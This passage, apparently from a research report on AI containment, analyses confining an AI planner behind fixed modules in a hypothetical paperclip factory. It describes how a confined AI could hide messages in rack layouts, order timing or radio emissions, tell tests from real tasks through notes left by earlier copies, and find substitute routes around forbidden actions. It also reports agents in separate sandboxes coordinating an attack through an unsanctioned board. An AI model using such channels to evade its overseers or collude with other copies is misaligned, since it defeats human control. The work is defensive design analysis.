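Lampson's first requirement is that a confined program keep nothing from one run to the next. Monroe's design follows this rule by wiping each copy of a model after its subtask, but a copy can still leave a record in its surroundings. A rack with 100 spaces, each full or empty, can store 100 bits, and a later copy of the executive can read them through layer 1's cameras. File names, machine settings and the descriptions on old orders can hold much more. Babcock and colleagues add that an AI under test might be able to read the remains of deleted files on a disk.

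Records can also connect copies running at the same time. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), OpenAI agents in separate sandboxes used an unsanctioned message board in July 2026 to coordinate an attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

Whether such records are dangerous depends on how the designers argued that the factory was safe. If they showed that R contains no forbidden outcome, the records make no difference, because R already covers every sequence of commands. But an argument that relies on the planner forgetting can fail. Monroe expects a fresh copy of a model to be unable to tell whether its task is real or a test, but the copy could learn this from a note left by an earlier one.

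Babcock and colleagues recommend that a container restore its hardware to a clean state after every test, and that the AI never get access that would let it rewrite the hardware's built-in software. A factory can treat its computers the same way, but its floor is harder to reset. If staff spent half an hour of every eight-hour shift returning the racks to a standard layout, the factory would lose about 6% of its working time. A reset also can't undo every change, because the factory has to keep the paperclips it makes.

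An easier measure is to limit what the executive can read. If layer 1 reports only how many spaces on the rack are full, there are 101 possible reports, and the rack carries less than 7 bits instead of 100. The executive could then no longer ask for the box in a particular space, so layer 0 would have to decide which box to fetch. That would make layer 0 more complicated and give its makers more to verify.

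### Physical and timing side effects

Disconnecting a computer from every network does not fully isolate it. Babcock and colleagues point out that a computer gives off radio signals that depend on what it is calculating, so an AI might send messages by adjusting its calculations. Shielding against this exists, but mostly the military uses it. A more ordinary problem is that developers sometimes break the isolation by adding a connection to get around a technical difficulty.

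The factory would leak information through timing as well. Suppose layer 3 sends each order as soon as the executive requests it, and the supplier's computer records when it arrives. The executive can add about 10 bits of information to each order by choosing the millisecond within a given second. If layer 3 sends orders only on whole seconds, the executive can no longer choose the millisecond, but it can still choose the second, and each order is delayed by half a second on average. If layer 3 sends the whole day's orders at noon, the time of day carries no information, but an urgent order may have to wait almost 24 hours.

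Physical work is harder to disguise without losing output. To hide how long each task takes, layer 0 would have to make every task last as long as the slowest one. If tasks average two seconds and the slowest takes five, the factory would get 60% less done. Steven Lipner's *A Comment on the Confinement Problem* (1975) found the same pattern in computers. According to Purdue University's slides on the paper, it concludes that designers can close storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency, but that closing covert channels carries an unreasonable performance penalty.

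For most factories, hiding every task's duration would not be worthwhile. A listener outside the building gains little from knowing how long an arm took to lift a box, unless the listener is another AI system or a person working with the executive. Designers worried about such a collaborator could cap the rate of leakage, as Lampson suggested, and focus on channels that reach people with authority or machines that can act.

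Side effects that carry no message need separate limits. Ten arms that draw up to 5 kilowatts each can overload a 40-kilowatt supply while every arm stays below its speed cap. If the power fails, the lock on the safety gate may fail too. A limiter on the supply that lets only eight arms run at full power would prevent the overload, but could cut peak output by up to a fifth. A gate that locks when it loses power would protect people if the limiter failed. Heat, dust and vibration may need limits too. A designer can't count on the module limits to cover them, since the makers of each arm had no reason to consider the combined effect of ten arms on the building.

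### Whether confinement can be proved

Two of the main works on confining advanced AI describe confinement as a worthwhile but incomplete safeguard. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) discuss an "oracle", an AI that acts on the world only by answering questions. In this report's terms, an oracle is a planner whose only module prints text. They consider an oracle safer than an unrestricted AI but still potentially dangerous, partly because it could manipulate the people who read its answers.

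Babcock and colleagues wanted a container in which researchers could test an AI with unknown goals and abilities. In 2016 they found that no available software met all their requirements, which included blocking unintended channels and protecting the logs. They proposed surrounding the AI with several overlapping layers of protection and adding alarms so that developers could shut it down if it broke through a layer. They also sorted measures from light ones, such as an easily reached off switch, to heavy ones that severely reduce the AI's usefulness. They thought light measures were enough for the research of the time, but probably not for an AI that could improve itself.

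This approach assumes that an AI which gets through one layer will set off an alarm before it gets through the next. That is reasonable if the AI has to break out of one program after another, but much less so if it sends a manager a persuasive report through an approved channel, which doesn't require breaking out of any program.

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016 preprint, journal version 2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues make the stronger claim that containing a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, is impossible in principle. Their theorem is that no procedure can determine, for every program and every input, whether running the program on that input will harm people.

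The proof assumes that such a procedure exists. For any program T and input I, one can write a new program that first runs T on I and then does something harmful. The new program causes harm if and only if T finishes. The procedure could therefore be used to determine whether any given program finishes on any given input, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this. Alfonseca and colleagues then assume that a superintelligence can run any program and takes the state of the world as its input. They conclude that nobody can compute whether to let it act.

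The theorem is correct, but it doesn't cover a planner with a small, fixed command set whose effects engineers have modelled. Engineers can check that R ∩ F = ∅ without predicting what the planner will compute, because its output will be one of the listed commands whatever program it runs. If the model has a finite number of states, the check always ends.

The paper also defines containment more strictly than a factory needs. Its control strategy must stop harmful actions and allow all others. A factory's modules can also block many harmless actions if that keeps the modules simple, as Linux does when it rejects small programs it cannot verify.

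Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. They accept that engineers can verify restricted classes of programs, but argue that this won't help with superintelligence, because a machine would need powerful sensors and input as complex as the world to help with epidemics or poverty. The theorem does not establish this claim about which machines would be useful. A planner could also take in unlimited information and still have only a few ways to act.

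Their own example shows that people can sometimes settle a particular case of an undecidable problem, even though no procedure can settle every case. They describe a contest to find which small program writes the most symbols before it stops. For programs with five internal states, they report that nobody knew whether the record holder, which runs for 47,176,870 steps, was the best possible. In 2024 an online group of mathematicians and programmers proved that it was. The proof took years of work on a system small enough to analyse.

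The result becomes relevant again if the commands can reach a general-purpose computer. Babcock and colleagues mention players of a Super Mario game who used only the controller to make the console run their own code. A controller has about a dozen buttons, each designed to have a simple effect in the game, such as running or jumping. A designer who calculated R from that description would have missed this exploit, because it depended on faults in the program. The model of a module's effects therefore has to describe the machine that receives the commands, and if that machine can run arbitrary programs, the model may be far too large to check.

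### Can a capable planner always find another way?

A common argument against lists of forbidden actions is that a planner will replace each one with something almost identical. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, calls the replacement the nearest unblocked strategy. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on the mathematics and AI alignment website Arbital, gives the example of an AI whose goal is to make people happy. It plans to give them heroin. When its programmers penalise that, it switches to cocaine. When they penalise every known drug, it starts to design a new one. When they penalise any machine that gives people drugs, it plans to pay humans to do it.

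The argument, as stated, applies only if the AI searches for actions by their results, so that another action with the same result will do just as well. The domain must also be too rich for the designers to list every close substitute, and they must be unable to tell the AI exactly what they value. A designer who forbids the centre square in noughts and crosses can check that none of the other eight squares plays the same role, but nobody can make such a check in chemistry or business. The article's evidence is mostly an analogy with people, who often respond to a new law by doing something very similar that falls just outside it.

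One commenter on the article agreed with the reasoning but thought it was mainly a reason not to build such an AI at all, since nobody sensible would try to fix a bad goal by adding one penalty after another. A similar objection applies to the fixed-module proposal, because it deliberately accepts a planner whose goal may be terrible.

Arbital recommends listing what an AI may do instead of what it may not. A fixed command set lists the allowed commands but not their allowed effects, and a planner can search for substitutes among the effects. In the leased hall example, the substitutes were buying or borrowing a hall and hiring a contractor.

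Some people who debate AI risk reply that it is easy to think of a loophole for each new constraint, but that the argument tacitly assumes the loopholes stay equally easy to use. Each one may be harder to use than the one before. A planner with an unlimited goal might take over a country to get more metal. A takeover becomes much harder and brings the planner much less if it gains nothing from making more than a million paperclips, may spend only $10,000, has a year to finish and must cause no deaths. On this view, designers can keep adding constraints until the harmful plan is beyond the planner's ability or honest work is the easier way to reach its goal, and they do not have to make harm impossible.

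Modules can enforce three of these constraints, which is useful if nobody trusts the planner's goal. Layer 3 can cap spending, layer 0 can stop after a million paperclips, and a timer can cut the power after a year. The ban on causing deaths is much harder to build into a module, because the module would have to predict the distant effects of each command on people. Even the other three limits hold only for effects that go through the modules.

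Either side can be right, depending on how much worse the planner's next option is. Suppose an executive is trying to get robots into a forbidden hall, and would succeed 30% of the time by leasing them, 28% by buying them and 2% by persuading a contractor. If the designers block only leasing, its chance falls from 30% to 28%, much as Yudkowsky would expect. If they block both leasing and buying, it falls to 2%, which supports the reply. Nobody has measured these gaps for a real planner in a rich domain, so the dispute is still largely a matter of judgement.

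Even a 2% chance of success is too high if the executive can keep trying. Difficulty therefore protects much better when a failed attempt alerts someone. That is more likely when a contractor refuses and complains than when the executive hides a signal in the timing of orders.

Difficulty also depends on the planner. Routes that are too hard for one executive may be easy for its successor, even if the modules don't change. A factory that relies on difficulty therefore needs new tests each time its designers upgrade the executive. If they have instead shown that R contains no forbidden outcome, the upgrade does not affect the proof, but they should search again for missing channels, because the new executive may be able to use effects that the old one never found.

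## What fixed modules cost, and whether builders would keep them

A commenter on Monroe's 2018 post *Safe AIs through engineering principles* agreed that a very limited AI would be safer but expected it to be "proportionately less useful". The commenter wanted an AI that was both safe and powerful, because it could help stop other people from releasing a powerful and unsafe one, and because only a highly competent AI could do much to cure disease, protect the environment or explore the stars. Someone replied that more limited agents could do all of this, only more slowly and less efficiently, and was told that people could also do it with slide rules and scratch paper, given enough time.

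The defender of limited AI thought this comparison unfair, because specialised systems could multiply the output of existing engineers. The engineers would set the goals, while the AI proposed designs and tested them in simulation. That might be enough even to develop treatments for ageing.

Delay affects the commenter's two reasons differently. A treatment that arrives five years late still works, although people will have died waiting for it, but a system meant to stop someone else's dangerous AI is useless if it arrives after that AI. The word "proportionately" is also doubtful, because a limit may remove much of the danger and little of the useful work, or the reverse.

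### Drexler's specialists

Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, proposed to recover the lost ability by combining specialists. The paper assumes that AI systems can already improve AI systems, that nobody understands how they work inside, and that companies will use them anyway. Drexler would have such a system do only one job, writing the smallest program that can learn as well as the original. (MDL stands for minimum description length, a measure of the information needed to specify something.) The small program would keep general methods for learning a language, for example, but no vocabulary, since words take up a lot of space and a teacher can easily supply them. Detailed plans for acting in the world should disappear too, because they depend on facts that a general learner does not need.

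Engineers would then copy the program and teach each copy one subject, using material they had checked. A second round of compression could remove the ability to learn, leaving a fixed specialist. Each specialist would exchange tasks and results in a narrow format, such as equations or engineering specifications, and could start every task from the same state.

Drexler's main example is a system for engineering design. One specialist discusses the requirements with a person in words and sketches, and another turns them into a formal specification. Others generate designs, simulate them and score them, and a curator stores the best ones in a catalogue for later searches. The catalogue lets the system improve even if none of its specialists changes, which would recover part of what is lost by freezing them. But the catalogue is also a memory, so a designer whose safety argument relies on the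 system forgetting would have to be as suspicious of it as of marks left on a factory rack.

Unlike the paperclip factory, which limits what each part does, Drexler's proposal limits what each part knows. A design program that has never learned anything about people would have difficulty manipulating them. But the factory's executive needs to know about suppliers, prices and leases, and Drexler admits that judging what a system could infer from such everyday knowledge can be extremely hard. He also warns that people could build risky systems from safe components, so his techniques cannot ensure safety by themselves.

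In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) goes further and argues that specialists could provide every ability people want from a general AI. He calls the result comprehensive AI services, a growing collection of systems that each perform certain tasks, including developing new services. If no existing service can do a job, the development services produce one that can. Customers want cars driven, patients cared for and theorems proved, but no single service needs all of those abilities, so Drexler sees little practical reason to build one self-modifying agent that has them all. Separate components are also easier to test and reuse, and competing versions can check one another.

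This account is a better argument for specialised modules than for fixed ones. The services cover everything only because developers keep adding new ones. If the factory's executive could order a new service whenever it liked, it could get a tool without the old ones' limits, which is the substitute route again. If people have to approve every new service, the factory may have to wait for them. Drexler replies that guiding development towards what people want is part of the work's value, not an obstacle to it. But he accepts that no sharp line separates services from agents, and that linked services might unintentionally start to behave like an agent. He also expects people to build general agents eventually unless someone prevents them.

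### Why agents might win

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by Gwern Branwen, argues that competition favours systems with more freedom to act. It responds to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who had suggested that advanced AI could work like Google Maps. Maps scores the possible routes and shows the best one, but it does not drive the car. Branwen calls such a system a tool, and a system that carries out its own choices an agent.

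Part of the argument is about speed. According to Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, speeding up one step of a process cannot save more time than that step takes. If a person who approves trades accounts for half of a trading system's delay, even an infinitely fast AI can at most double its speed. People can also make the results worse. In chess contests between teams of people and programs, the people helped at first, but from around 2007 their mistakes increasingly decided games.

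Fixed modules avoid most of this problem because nobody has to approve each command. An executive that works through frozen modules is already an agent in Branwen's sense. A builder can also use Amdahl's law to estimate how much a limit would slow the whole task. Suppose arm movements take up 40% of the time it takes to make a batch of paperclips, and a speed cap makes each movement take 50% longer. The batch then takes 20% longer. If movements took up only 5% of the time, the same cap would add 2.5%.

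Branwen also argues that agents learn better than tools, and fixing the modules does not avoid this problem so easily. A system can learn more if it chooses its own data, decides how long to work on each problem and helps to design its own networks. The Go program AlphaGo reached professional strength by imitating human games, but became superhuman by playing against itself. An agent can also choose to only answer questions, so with enough experience it should do at least as well as a tool. The same reasoning applies to a planner that can edit its modules, since it can leave them alone when editing would not help. Exo's agents cut their costs by editing their own tools.

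But builders can get many of these gains before they fix the modules. AlphaGo trained against itself during development, then played Lee Sedol in 2016 with its networks fixed. Hard-wiring gives up only what a system would learn after deployment, which matters little if its task hardly changes. Branwen's comparison also measures performance by the system's own goal, and if that goal is terrible, a more effective planner is more dangerous.

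Branwen concedes that agents are harder to build and can need much more computing power to train, and that laws or fears of rare disasters may slow their adoption. But *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, notes that AI companies are trying to make their systems more agentic because users want it. A planner with fixed modules can partly meet this demand for systems that act.

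### When modules train together

Competition could also blur the boundaries between modules before anyone freezes them. Engineers can train a vision module to locate objects, then train a controller to use its reports. Or they can train both together, so that when the robot drops a part, training adjusts the weights of both in whatever direction would have made the drop less likely.

Joint training is often more efficient because the vision module learns to supply what the controller needs. But its outputs may stop matching their labels. For example, a number labelled "distance to box" might become too high for boxes that are not worth picking up. The system would still have two parts, but engineers would learn much less from testing the vision module alone. If they froze the module afterwards, its distance estimates would still be affected by whether a box is worth picking up.

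Levine, Finn and colleagues (2016) compared the two approaches on a real robot in *End-to-End Training of Deep Visuomotor Policies*. They first trained a network's vision layers to locate objects. In one version they kept those layers fixed while the controller learned, and in the other they trained everything together. The table gives success rates with objects in the same positions as in training.

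| Task | Vision layers fixed | Everything trained together |
|---|---|---|
| Hanging a coat hanger on a rack | 88.9% | 100% |
| Fitting a block into a shape-sorting cube | 70.4% | 96.3% |
| Placing a toy hammer's claw under a nail | 62.2% | 91.1% |
| Screwing a cap onto a bottle | 55.6% | 88.9% |

Fixing the vision layers lowered performance by 11 to 33 percentage points. The experiment is old, and each figure comes from at most a few dozen trials. The fixed layers had also learned only to locate objects, so a module with a better-chosen task might have reduced the loss. Even so, a builder who saw these results would be tempted to train everything together.

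For systems that must be extremely accurate, such as self-driving cars, joint training can need exponentially more examples than training meaningful parts separately. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016), both of Mobileye, constructed cases where this happens in *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training*, but they did not establish how often it happens.

Drexler gives a more concrete reason to expect specialisation to last. A system that learns only from roads will rarely see a child run after a ball, but a separate model of human behaviour can learn about this from playgrounds and serve many products. His account of self-driving cars also shows that companies can combine fixed software with steady improvement. The manufacturer pools data from the whole fleet and retrains the software centrally, rather than having each car learn individually, and can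 test each new version before releasing it.

Large language models have weakened part of this case. In 2019 Drexler doubted that anyone would gain much by training one undifferentiated system on radically different tasks, yet a single model can now translate, write code and answer medical questions. But it can still make sense for a general model to call on specialised modules. A chess engine, for example, has the rules built in, so it can't make an illegal move, and it needs very little computing power. Specialised modules are most likely to last where they are cheaper to run or more reliable than a general model, and builders lose least by fixing them there.

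Some people also object that anyone who could build a trustworthy safety module should put it in charge and discard the rest of the AI. This makes sense for a module that can judge any plan in any situation, but not for a speed limiter, which can be completely reliable without being able to run a factory.

### Robots with a planner and a controller

Some of the newest robots have roughly the same structure as the paperclip factory. In *Gemini Robotics* (2025), Google DeepMind introduced a reasoning model, which plans, paired with a control model, which turns camera images and instructions into movement. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes the reasoning model as the backbone of a general robot system when combined with a control model.

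According to Innovation Post's *Ecco Gemini Robotics 2*, the reasoning model in version 2 plans multi-step tasks, talks to people, coordinates robots and leaves movement to the control model. It can also call Google Search and user-defined functions. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) presents this tool use as one of the model's main advances. It also complicates containment, because the planner can then have effects that do not pass through the control model.

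The control model is broad. It accepts instructions in ordinary language, and developers can use it with industrial arms, simple grippers or complete humanoids. Google DeepMind also built the first control model on the foundations of the reasoning model, so a flaw in one could have carried over to the other. The two levels divide the work, but they are not as independent as a designer would want a planner and its limits to be.

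Developers change the control model by training it before use. Innovation Post reports that adapting it to a new two-armed robot takes a few hours of training. Digital Trends' *Google’s new AI gives robots better balance, smarter hands, and teamwork capabilities* says that the offline version can adapt with as few as 200 examples. Such models normally keep their weights fixed while they operate, and the reasoning model instructs the control model but does not retrain it.

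However, the control model does not stay the same for long. Google DeepMind announced version 2 on 30 July 2026 in Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (2026). On 10 November, 103 days later, Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) announced a control model with better dexterity, reliability and safety.

The results for version 2 show why builders would not want to freeze it. In tests reported by Innovation Post, a humanoid robot succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36% of attempts to screw one in. It closed a rubbish bag in 44% of attempts and picked objects up from the floor in 45.7%. Google DeepMind also acknowledged that the robot needed to move faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Gemini Robotics 2* (2026). The control model did better at tasks that resemble factory work. Using two arms with simple grippers, it succeeded at 89.6%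 of precise insertions, although a production line would normally need a much higher rate.

The safety controllers beneath the control model vary by robot. When Google DeepMind introduced the first version, it said engineers could connect its models to low-level controllers made for each robot, which handle things like collisions, contact forces and balance. Digital Trends reports that the reasoning model in version 2 can also detect when a person is too close and bring the robot to a safe stop. This is a useful extra precaution, but that stop depends on the planner, and a containment design needs one that works even if the planner never triggers it.

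The reasoning model is also too slow to replace such a controller. In Google DeepMind's tests, it recognised when an action should end 91.3% of the time, with an average timing error of 0.96 seconds. That may be accurate enough for deciding that a bag is closed, but a robot moving at 2 m/s would travel 1.9 metres in that time, nearly three times its stopping distance on a dry floor.

### The price of a restricted plan

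Software agents show the drawbacks of confinement more clearly, because researchers have run the same tasks with and without it. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, a system that protects an agent from hostile instructions hidden in the emails, files and web pages it reads.

In CaMeL, one language model receives only the user's request and writes a plan as a program in a restricted version of Python. Another model, which cannot call any tools, extracts facts from untrusted text. An interpreter runs the program and records where each piece of data came from. It checks every tool call against the rules before making it, and can block a call that would, for example, send a confidential file to someone who isn't allowed to read it.

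The researchers tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks that involve office work, banking, travel and messaging. The first version of their paper reported that CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks with its security guarantees in place. A revised version later in 2025 reported 77%, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent. By the later figures, CaMeL completed about one-twelfth fewer tasks than the unprotected agent. It also used nearly three times as many tokens, the units of text by which companies charge for language models.

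Some of the lost tasks were requests such as "do what this email asks". CaMeL's planner has to write the program without reading the email, so it can't include steps given only in the email.

Performance drops much more when nearly every step depends on what the agent sees. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The planner writes a complete plan in advance, with branches for what might appear. On OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, the design kept at most 57% of the leading models' performance.

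These results show how much useful work depends on the freedom to change a plan. Because both designs trust the planner and guard against outsiders, the results don't measure how well fixed modules would contain a hostile planner. The factory's executive would still be free to change its plan, because it could read layer 1's reports before choosing its next command. Its losses might therefore be closer to those of the agent under ContrAgent, which could also react to results and completed almost as many permitted tasks with the monitor as without it. But the executive would lose more if its work often required commands that no module accepts.

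### Which builders could afford it

The burden of fixing a module depends heavily on how often it needs to change, because every new version needs new tests. If 100 robots each completed one trial a minute, day and night, the three million trials needed to show a failure rate below one in a million would take three weeks. That is about 1% of the service life of a module used for five years, but a fifth of the time between versions for a module that its makers replace every 103 days.

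Builders can reduce the drawbacks of fixed modules by freezing the safety check and letting the skill change. If the speed limiter, laser scanner and brakes are separate from the learned controller, engineers can replace the controller every few months without verifying the limiter again. They still have to check that the new controller doesn't violate the limiter's assumptions, for example by picking up heavier loads. This gives up the 2021 respondent's idea of freezing every layer below the executive, but it still freezes the part that prevents collisions. It works only for hazards that a simple check can detect, so it helps less with layer 3, whose orders can do harm in ways no sensor measures.

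Fixed modules therefore suit work that changes little for years and has hazards engineers already understand. Examples include a factory that makes one product and a warehouse where robots move standard boxes. Their owners lose some speed and flexibility, but serious accidents are also expensive, and a simple limiter can prevent many of them. Fixed modules may also suit routine software jobs with written rules, such as changing airline bookings.

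Household help, business strategy and scientific research are much harder to fit this pattern. A household robot meets new objects every week, and a research system may need a tool that nobody has built yet. If builders freeze the modules, the system will soon be unable to do some of the work. Constantly revising the modules leaves little time to test each version, and the list of forbidden outcomes may be out of date before the builders finish. They could give the modules broader commands that rarely need revision, such as free text or program code, but those are the hardest to analyse.

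Even if builders could accept a limit's drawbacks, whether they would keep it depends partly on their incentives. The US Air Force has kept its ground-avoidance system for years, partly because it is designed not to interfere with the pilot. But the makers of the Therac-25 dropped the interlocks used in their earlier machine and relied on software instead. A company that has gone years without an accident may make the same mistake and remove its limit, even if the limit is what prevented accidents.

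Regulation can remove some of the temptation. If every manufacturer in a market has to fit the same limiter, none of them loses customers to a competitor by fitting it. The rule would be easiest to enforce in a factory, where an inspector can examine the limiter and measure how fast an arm moves. It would be much harder to enforce on companies racing to build better AI. Their planners work mostly in software, and the companies would have the strongest reasons to let a planner revise its own modules, because each new tool might put them ahead of a rival.
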